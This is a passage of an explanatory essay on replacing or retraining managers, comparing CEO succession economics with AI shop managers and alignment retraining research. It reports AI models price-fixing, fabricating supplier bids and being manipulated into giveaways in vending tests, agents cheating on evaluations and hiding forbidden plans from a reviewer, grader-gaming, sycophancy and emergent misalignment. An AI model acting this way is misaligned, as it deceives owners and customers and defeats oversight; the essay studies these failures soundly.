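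Employers may deliberately avoid candidates who are hard to assess. Analytics FC's *Special Ones?* (2021) describes the economist Marko Terviö's argument that clubs have an incentive to hire experienced but average coaches, because nobody knows how good a newcomer is until he has had a job. Peeters and Szymanski confirmed the pattern in English football. The same few coaches then move from club to club, and dismissals do little to improve the general standard of coaching.

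A desperate employer may do the opposite. In van Ours's model, managers' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a club earns nothing if its manager's ability is below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the present manager is at 0.55. A newcomer will be slightly worse on average, at 0.5, but has a 40% chance of reaching the minimum, which the present manager cannot do. The club should replace him, and a company that will otherwise go bankrupt might do the same. Boards can therefore act sensibly and still appoint successors who are worse on average.

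Many boards also start looking for a successor late. *CEO succession roulette* (2022) cites a 2014 survey of American directors who judged only 17% of companies effective at succession planning. It also cites an estimate that 43% of changes of chief executive at large companies worldwide don't follow an established process. According to *Changing of the Guards*, companies with a formal plan have fewer forced departures and fewer temporary chief executives. Planning may help a board replace a weak manager before it has to fire her, although well-run companies may also be more likely to plan.

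A firm replacing an AI manager can choose from the models it can license or run itself. Thousands of firms can use the same model at once, so candidates don't become scarce when rivals appoint them. But a few developers make most of the capable models, so a long list of candidates may contain less variety than it appears.

### Trials before the appointment

An owner can have several AI models do part of the job before choosing one, which should give her a much higher *r* than a board gets from interviews. She can replay the old manager's log with each candidate, or put them all in charge of the same simulated business. Andon Labs does the latter in its Vending-Bench tests, where each model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into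 an average of just over $8,000 over five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

Regression to the mean also applies to these scores. The model with the best average over five runs probably had some good luck, so its owner should expect it to do slightly worse in the job than in the test. The more candidates she compares on a few runs each, the more the winner's score will overestimate its ability. She can correct for this by running the winner again on new cases and ignoring its earlier score.

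The ranking also depends on whether the owner counts conduct as well as profit. An owner who looked only at the final balance might appoint a model that would break the law. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but behaved better. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, which joined price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. With only 12 runs each, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to collude. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record in the competitive version of the test, averaging $11,182, while fabricating supplier bids.

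A parallel trial in the real business avoids the simulator's assumptions. The candidate receives the same information as the present manager and records what it would do, but has no authority to act. If the two models agree on 950 of 1,000 refund requests, a person has to read only the other 50, though this review misses any request that both models handle wrongly in the same way. The trial also shows little about negotiation, because customers respond only to the model that can give them a discount.

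The owner can then give the new model authority and return to the old one if it fails. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be 3 points a year better or 3 points worse than the present manager. If the appointment is permanent, the expected gain is zero. If one month is enough to tell which it is, and the owner can switch back at no cost, a bad candidate loses 0.25 points and a good one gains 3 over the year. The expected gain is then about 1.4 points. In practice, a month may not be enough. Going back to the old model also doesn't recover money already spent, and customers who were getting free crisps may still expect them.

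### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let successive versions of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

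The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss and told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. After one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees entitled to 25% off, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

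In December, Anthropic described the second phase in a further report, *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models were running the shop and weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, but much else had changed too.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Result | Lost about a fifth of its starting money | Few loss-making weeks |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes, chat and price changes | Also customer records, the purchase cost of each item, a web browser and payment links |
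| Procedure | Often quoted prices without research | Instructions to check price and delivery time first |
| AI agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a chief executive and a merchandise designer |
| Sites | One shop in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London |
| Customers | Staff who pressed for discounts | Staff who had begun to tire of doing so |

The newer models may have been better shopkeepers, but these results can't show by how much. Anthropic lists the instruction to check prices and delivery times among the most effective changes, and the old model might have made money with the same instruction. To separate the causes, Anthropic could have run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools. It also adjusted the system throughout, so the phases had no clear boundary.

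A trial with a few well-behaved customers can make an unreliable AI manager look reliable. In a test at the Wall Street Journal, an early version of Claudius that ran on Sonnet 3.7 kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of staff could talk to it, according to the Hebrew account in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Over more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. Over three weeks, the shop gave away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000.

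In 2026 the experiment moved into ordinary shops. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Andon Labs' AI-run stores and cafés back to the office refrigerator. *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* (KTVU) reports that Luna had $100,000 and a three-year lease at Andon Market, and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These are new businesses with different costs and customers, so their results can't be added to the comparison between the first two phases.

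Anthropic got a clearer comparison from a different job. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate a robot dog on its own and got stuck trying to connect to it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed in the original experiment. A successor can therefore be far more capable within a year. But the job differed from management, because connecting to a robot either works or it doesn't and nobody was trying to talk the model into a bad decision.

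### Faults that a successor repeats

The newer versions of Claudius were better at finding suppliers and setting prices, but Anthropic's staff could still exploit their eagerness to please. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It had trained every version to be helpful, and none specifically to run a shop. So a new model from the same developer can be more capable and still have the weakness that led the owner to replace the old one.

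Giving Claudius an AI supervisor had the same problem. The supervisor, a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, neither agent noticed that American law bans trading in onion futures.

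Models can also pass on faults through text that appears harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which they filtered and used to train another copy of the original model. This training raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies. This seems to happen because both models start from the same weights, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's preferences.

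The effect mostly did not appear when the two models started from different weights. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) later found that it was fragile and that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The effect could therefore explain a shared fault, but it is not the most likely explanation. A new model trained on the old one's decisions can also learn bad habits that are visible in those decisions, such as giving a discount to anyone who asks twice.

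Companies face a milder version of this problem when they promote from within, since an insider may have helped to design the strategy that failed. In the 2002 paper by Huson and colleagues, 81% of new chief executives were insiders. The published version, *Managerial succession and firm performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004), reports larger improvements after the appointment of an outsider. But for forced departures alone, the 2002 paper shows no significant difference between insiders and outsiders. The owner of an AI manager can similarly look for a successor from another developer, although models from different developers also share many errors.

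She can test for repeated faults by keeping a record of everything that went wrong under earlier managers and giving each candidate new versions of the same situations. The record should go back further than the last model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and then a shift back towards the earlier models' behaviour in Fable 5.

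## Retraining the system instead of replacing it

An owner who finds a fault in an AI manager can retrain it instead of replacing it. If the model forecasts sales well but gives a discount to anyone who asks twice, she may prefer to keep it and train it to stop giving those discounts. Researchers have shown that retraining can correct many kinds of fault. But it sometimes changes behaviour that nobody meant to change, and a model can learn to pass the test that revealed a fault while still having the fault.

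### From a complaint to a new version

Whoever holds the weights has to start by turning the complaint into training data. For the discount habit, this could be 2,000 conversations in which a customer asks again after a refusal. Each conversation needs either a good reply for the model to imitate or a way to score the model's own replies.

The training software then runs the model on a few conversations at a time and adjusts the weights after each batch, as in the original training. After many batches, the owner has a new set of weights, which she saves alongside the old set. She tests whether the new version still gives in to persistent customers and whether it can still do the rest of its job.

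If the tests go well, she installs the new version wherever the old one was working. A chain with 500 human shop managers would have to persuade each of them to stop giving discounts, and some would carry on. With a shared model, all 500 shops can change overnight, but any new fault will spread just as fast, so it is safer to start with a few shops.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company retrained GPT-4o, which had five major updates in ChatGPT in about a year. OpenAI's staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them into a new version. Before release, they give it standard questions and safety tests, and experienced employees talk to it to see whether anything feels wrong. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with other users'.

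### Examples and rewards

When an owner trains a model on examples, the software tries to reduce a number called the loss:

*loss = −log(probability that the model gives the example reply)*

If the model gives the desired refusal only 10% of the time, the loss is 2.3. If training raises that rate to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1.

The owner therefore has to know the right reply in each case. This is easy for discounts, because her own policy settles it, but very hard for takeovers. She also has to include examples where a discount is right. If every example ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse everyone, including the customer whose crisps arrived crushed.

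Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, without needing example answers. The model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and the software makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The owner only has to recognise a good result, so the model may find a better approach than she would have thought of, or one she would have forbidden. For example, if the reward is monthly profit, lying to a supplier can score as well as careful buying.

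Developers usually combine several rewards, and how they weight each one can decide what the model learns. For example, a program might score a model's replies to a shop's customers from 0 to 1 for following company policy, and the customers might rate the replies on the same scale.

| Reply to a repeated request for a discount | Policy score | Customer rating | Total if the rating counts for 20% | Total if the rating counts for 50% |
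|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses politely | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Gives the discount | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Training would make the model refuse in the first case but give in once the rating counts for more than about 46%. This can happen without anyone writing an instruction to give in or noticing that the balance has changed.

OpenAI uses both methods. It trains its models first on ideal replies that people or existing models wrote, and then by reward.

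### Ten faults in ten models' behaviour

The strongest evidence that retraining can correct faults comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the retraining. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, power seeking, revealing private information and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each, they gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a small open-weight model to correct.

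The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. It then received a score and tried again, and could build on the other four agents' findings. The agents were not allowed to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI system read their code to enforce these rules.

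Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

*share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)*

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. A single low share pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. An agent therefore gained little by fixing a fault on one test but not the others. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

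The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each fault, the leading methods also improved behaviour on a further test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods almost always did better in Petri, a program that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

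The ten results don't amount to ten cures, since a method that closes 26% of the gap leaves most of the fault in place. In some of the runs on sycophancy, probably the closest of the ten failures to a shopkeeper's eagerness to please, the full team of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those researchers already know how to test for.

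Earlier work also supports this result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's rules).

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose training methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

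This is weaker evidence of the researchers' ability than it seems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while the agents did so repeatedly. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

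On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap while six human researchers closed 20%. This comparison needs care because the human figure is an average across their proposals, and the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The price may matter more to an owner than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Cheap agents could make it practical to try many corrections to a fault that wouldn't justify hiring a specialist, if the owner has good tests to choose between them.

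Most of these experiments used models much smaller than those that run shops. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual training in good behaviour. It tried more than 50 sets of data over about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result covers only the ten faults, and Petri produced both the score that guided the search and the final result. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which an AI manager might well need.

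### Effects outside the lesson

Training that targets one behaviour can change others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies containing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Bad code alone was not enough, and what the model could infer from the context seems to have mattered. One possible explanation is that a model that learns to slip security holes into people's software also becomes more like a character who would do that. Other researchers explain the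 effect by the geometry of the model's internal calculations or by ordinary learning from the data. The cause remains unsettled.

An owner who wants her AI manager to bargain better might train it on successful negotiations. If the buyers in those negotiations often invent rival offers, the model could learn that lying is acceptable in general, including to her.

Something similar happened with a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting people who try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks this is one reason Opus 4.8 behaved better in Vending-Bench 2 but earned less, since it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

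| Reasoning setting | Final balance, Opus 4.7 | Final balance, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The lower row overstates how much removing the training reduced the balance. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense the model's memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs, which runs the test, suspects that Opus 4.8 forgot more as a result. At the High setting, Opus 4.8's balance was still 27% lower than Opus 4.7's, although the two models also differ in other ways.

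Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. That work had apparently not fully succeeded by the summer, when Claude Opus 5 set its record in the vending simulation. Besides inventing bids, the model broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic.

### Can anyone predict the side effects?

A careful owner might read the training data in advance to look for danger. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can spot it. They looked for ordinary-looking data that causes a particular unwanted behaviour which a human reader would have no reason to expect.

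The researchers used several search methods. In one, an AI system writes a description of a dataset, another generates about 150 questions and answers from it, and the researchers train a small model on them. They measure how often the model then shows the target behaviour, keep the most promising descriptions, and change them slightly to produce the next generation. Together, the methods produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets also worked on larger models and on models from other developers.

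Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets, some more surprising than others, and asked them to predict the effect of each. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right in 86% on the same datasets. An owner would be wise to have an AI model screen her training data as well as reading it herself, though the model would still misjudge about one dataset in seven.

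Ye and colleagues were looking for side effects, so the large number of datasets they found doesn't show that side effects are common. A dataset qualified if it raised the unwanted behaviour clearly above its usual rate, and the behaviour could still be rare after that. We don't know how often ordinary retraining has such effects. But the training data for Opus 4.7 looked ordinary too, and nobody had designed it to cause dishonesty.

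An owner can reduce the risk by testing for more than the fault she wants to fix. Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together when it retrained the early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that made one of the faults significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. But such checks catch only the side effects that someone thought to measure. A check on forecasting, stock control and profit would have missed Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

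### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o to make it more helpful and released a version that flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI, a company with about 500 million weekly users, thinks that this reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. This is the same shift in balance as in the discount example.

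The new version generally scored well on the standard questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for flattery, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user reactions and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Two of the cheaper remedies, new instructions and a return to an earlier version, repaired the damage from retraining. The return was quick because OpenAI had kept the old weights ready for use.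 OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether only much later.

OpenAI's two accounts place the blame slightly differently. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The account of 2 May goes further, calling the decision to release the update "the wrong call". OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but the company had no measure of whether the model followed them, while it had a very good measure of whether people liked the model's responses.

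Surveys of customers and staff could mislead the owner of an AI manager in the same way, since a manager that agrees to everything is popular. If she retrains it on those surveys, it will become even more agreeable, and for a while her figures will look better.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. The second promise may be more valuable, because a test for flattery catches a known fault, while the testers noticed something was wrong before anyone had named the problem.

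### Losing the symptom and keeping the cause

Suppose an AI manager gives too many discounts because its training made it eager to please. The owner sees this in a weekly discount report and retrains the model with a reward that falls whenever the report shows a discount. The discounts stop. The model may have become less eager to please, or it may now please people in ways the report doesn't count, such as refunds or free items. A similar shift happened at Anthropic's shop without any retraining, when its AI supervisor cut discounts but allowed far more refunds.

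This risk is greatest when the owner trains on the same measure that revealed the fault. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way raises the score, regardless of why she chose it. If hiding the fault takes a smaller change in the weights than removing it, the model may learn to hide it, even without any intention to deceive her.

Chen and colleagues found that when their agents optimised for just one test of a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, but it did when they optimised for several that tested the fault in different ways. For jailbreaks, one test added a string of odd characters to a harmful request, another had the model play a role, and a third reworded the request. A model that had only learned to recognise odd characters would fail the other two.

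After retraining, a pass on the old test tells the owner very little. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she has removed the cause or only the symptom. The model will pass the test she trained it on in both cases, so a pass leaves the chance of a real cure at 50%. On a new test that a model with the hidden fault would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises it to

*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77%*

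A second new test of the same quality, if independent of the first, raises it to 92%. But if the model fails one of the tests and she adds that test to the training, she can no longer use it as evidence and needs a new one.

She can also use up a test without training on it, by using it to pick the best of many retrained versions. The winner's score will then be too high. To handle this, Chen and colleagues chose among their leading methods with one set of unseen tests, then checked the chosen method with Petri. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem in their search for misleading datasets, and used one set of AI models to guide the search and another to judge the final candidates.

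Whoever retrains the system may also be tempted to cheat for a better score. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,601 attempts by their agents and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier result, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A human team with a bonus for removing the fault would have similar reasons to rerun the test.

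Models in training sometimes reason about the scoring too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the task. In some of these episodes, its assumptions about the grader led it to give an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic found no increase in bad behaviour as a result, and Opus 4.8 misled people less than earlier models. But a reviewing model pointed out that no test had looked specifically for behaviour that a model adopts only to do well in training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

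Replacing a model doesn't use up the owner's tests in this way. If she has kept her record of past faults private, a new model from another supplier has never trained on it, so its test results are as informative as the old model's were. To check a retrained model, she needs questions she hasn't yet used or an audit that looks directly for hidden objectives. She should therefore set some tests aside before retraining, while she still knows which ones the model hasn't trained on.

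## The threat of removal as an incentive

A chief executive has a salary and a reputation to lose, so the threat of dismissal may make her work harder, but it may also lead her to hide bad news. It isn't clear that a threat of replacement has either effect on an AI manager, which may have nothing at stake.

### What a dismissed manager loses

Employers can't watch their workers all day, so they need some other way to keep them working. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a theory of unemployment on this problem. In their model, a worker makes an effort if

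*chance of losing the job by slacking × (value of this job − value of the next best option) ≥ cost of the effort*

Suppose a year of slacking is worth £2,000 to a worker and carries a 20% chance of dismissal. She will work only if the job is worth at least £10,000 more to her than the alternative. If her employer checks half as often, that difference has to be at least £20,000.

The threat of dismissal works only if fired workers can't immediately find an equally good job. Employers therefore pay more than they need to fill the job. They hire fewer people at that wage, so some workers stay unemployed, and the risk of joining them makes workers fear dismissal. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, describes the lowest wage at which the threat works. That wage rises when unemployment falls, because a fired worker finds a new job sooner. It also rises when jobs are more likely to end for other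 reasons, because workers then have less to lose by being fired, as with a chief executive who already plans to retire next spring.

Most chief executives have a lot to lose from dismissal. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, cites evidence from Fee and colleagues that chief executives who leave take a significant pay cut and find worse jobs. But a board rarely catches a chief executive slacking because it sees only her results, so the strength of the threat depends on how much slacking raises her chance of dismissal.

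In the supermarket example, suppose that a chief executive of average ability would lose £10 million if she lost her job. Avoiding hard decisions would make her life easier but lower results by 2 points a year. The board will review her after three years. The table compares a board that puts the cost of replacing her at 1 point a year with one that puts it at 2.05 points, the figure that implied a dismissal rate of 2%.

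| Replacement cost, as the board sees it | Chance of dismissal if she works hard | Chance if she takes it easy | Expected cost to her of taking it easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12% | 28% | £1.6 million |
| 2.05 points | 0.9% | 3.7% | £0.28 million |

If the company is worth £1 billion, her easy life costs shareholders about £60 million over the three years. For each pound they lose, the threat of removal costs her less than 3p under the stricter board and less than half a penny under the more reluctant one.

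### How much work the threat does

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that an American chief executive's wealth rose or fell by $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, counting pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal together. At that rate, a chief executive who wasted $10 million on a new headquarters would lose $32,500. Shares gave a much stronger incentive than pay or the risk of dismissal, even though most chief executives owned only a tiny fraction of their company.

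Remesal asks how boards combine pay and dismissal, and what would change if dismissal became cheaper. In his model, the chief executive sees part of the company's cash flow before the owners do and could hide some of it for her own benefit. The owners discourage this by promising her future pay, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. They can't take away more than they have promised, so once a long enough run of bad results has reduced that pay to zero, dismissal is the only penalty left.

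Remesal fitted this model to 4,098 chief executives whom American companies appointed between 1993 and 2013. Like Taylor, he used structural estimation, but he didn't sort the departures into forced and voluntary beforehand. He estimates that boards dismiss 1.2% of chief executives a year for poor results, and that replacing one costs 3.4% of the company's assets, or $64 million at the median company. As a share of assets, this cost is a little over half of Taylor's estimate.

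| Companies | Replacement cost, % of assets | Dismissals per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4 | 1.2% |
| Smallest quarter | 1.7 | 4.0% |
| Largest quarter | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| Largest quarter, fewer independent directors | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Largest quarter, more independent directors | 0.6 | 2.5% |

Remesal treats a shortage of independent directors as a sign of bad governance. He calculates that large, badly governed companies could cut incentive pay by close to 30% without weakening their chief executives' incentives if replacing them cost as little as it does at large, well governed companies. The greater threat of dismissal would make up the difference.

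The 30% depends on imprecise estimates. The replacement cost of 4.6% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the real gap between the two groups could be much smaller. The pattern reverses among the smallest companies, where boards with more independent directors face higher replacement costs, perhaps because they choose better chief executives, who are harder to replace. The dismissal rate of 1.2% is far below the 4.4% to 6.4% a year that Jenter and Lewellen attribute to performance. If they are right, boards already use the threat of dismissal more than Remesal's model assumes, and lowering the replacement cost would reduce pay by less.

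Remesal concludes that dismissal threats play a small role and that most of a chief executive's incentives come from pay. He therefore agrees with Jensen and Murphy that the threat is currently weak, and adds that it is weak because boards find it so expensive to carry out.

### Why a rarely used threat can still work

A low dismissal rate can occur whether the threat of removal is strong or weak. If the threat worked perfectly, every chief executive would work hard, and boards would dismiss only the incapable and the unlucky. A board that would never fire anyone might have a similar dismissal rate. Chief executives in the two cases would expect different consequences for bad results, but a count of dismissals doesn't measure those expectations.

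The threat of dismissal can also influence a chief executive who is in no immediate danger. In Remesal's model, a chief executive with a large balance of promised pay would be dismissed only after several bad years, but each bad year brings her closer to dismissal. Many leave for other reasons first. If none did, a third of chief executives in the model would be dismissed for poor results within 21 years, about twice as many as when the model includes other departures.

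A threat that boards rarely carry out still has to be believable, which is difficult because firing a chief executive after bad results can't change how hard she worked. A sensible board asks only whether a successor would do better. Jacques Crémer argued in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) that an employer may therefore gain from not knowing why results were bad.

Suppose a very able chief executive has a 20% chance of a bad result if she works hard and a 50% chance if she doesn't. A distant board sees only the result and fires her if it is bad, because it takes that as a sign of low ability. Slacking then raises her risk of dismissal by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of £3 million if the job is worth £10 million to her. A board that follows the business closely will discover that she is very able and keep her whatever the result, because it couldn't find anyone better. She knows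 this in advance, so the threat of dismissal gives her no reason to work hard.

Carrying out its threat means that the distant board loses an able and hard-working manager one time in five. Distance is worth that loss only if effort matters a great deal and good successors are easy to find. Crémer's argument doesn't count against comparing a company with its peers, which makes both ability and effort easier to see. Information weakens the threat when it persuades a board to keep a manager who hasn't tried.

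### Bad news and severance pay

A chief executive often learns that a plan is failing before the directors do. If telling them would get her fired, she has a reason to wait in the hope of better figures and to describe the problem as a delay. A stronger threat of removal gives her more reason to do both.

Roman Inderst and Holger Mueller analysed the problem in *CEO Replacement under Private Information* (2010). In their model, only the chief executive has the information the board needs to decide whether to replace her, and severance pay can persuade her to reveal it. Suppose the head of the supermarket chain knows that its new large stores will fail. If she keeps quiet, she can stay for two more years in a job worth £3 million a year more to her than her next best option. She loses nothing by telling the board if her severance is at least £6 million. The owners would still gain from paying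 that amount if a successor who closed the stores now would save them £40 million.

But the severance payment mustn't be so generous that a chief executive whose stores are doing well also takes it and leaves. The owners therefore have to pay more to those who stay and succeed, so honest reporting costs them both the severance and the higher pay. Because of this expense, boards in Inderst and Mueller's model still replace too few chief executives.

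Severance pay also weakens the threat of dismissal. If dismissal costs the chief executive £10 million and she receives £6 million in severance, she loses only £4 million. With the stricter board in the earlier table, the expected cost of taking it easy falls from £1.6 million to about £0.6 million. Owners could try to pay severance only to chief executives who report trouble early, but directors would find it hard to establish when a chief executive first knew about the trouble.

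Remesal cites David Yermack's estimate that separation packages at Fortune 500 companies averaged $5.4 million between 1996 and 2002. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 2% of what Remesal estimates the average company in his sample loses by replacing its chief executive. A board that wants its chief executive to report bad news sooner could therefore raise severance considerably without adding much to the total cost of a replacement.

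### What an AI system has to lose

A person has something to lose in almost any job, because she needs an income and cares what others think of her. An AI manager has no salary to lose and no next best job. If nothing in the system favours staying in the role, the left side of Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition is zero and the threat of removal has no effect. The owner can then only select a better model or correct the one she has.

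The owner may not need the threat of removal, though, because an AI manager may not dislike effort, as Shapiro and Stiglitz assume workers do. If it checks two suppliers when it should have checked ten, it may have stopped because its training rewarded short answers or because its software limits how long it computes. The owner can change the training or the limit without threatening to replace the manager.

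It is also unclear what the system would lose if it were replaced. If one model runs 5,000 shops and one of them switches to another supplier's model, the same weights still run the other 4,999. An AI agent with years of notes about a single shop could lose more, but only if the owner deletes the notes.

Crémer's argument also suggests that an owner who has seen a model do well on 1,000 tests would probably be bluffing if she threatened to replace it after one bad month. She already knows the model's ability almost exactly, so one bad month would hardly change her mind.

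An AI system's supplier loses revenue when a customer leaves, but if it has 10,000 similar customers, one shop accounts for only a ten-thousandth of that revenue. A shop owner's threat to leave therefore gives the supplier little incentive unless many other customers would leave over the same fault.

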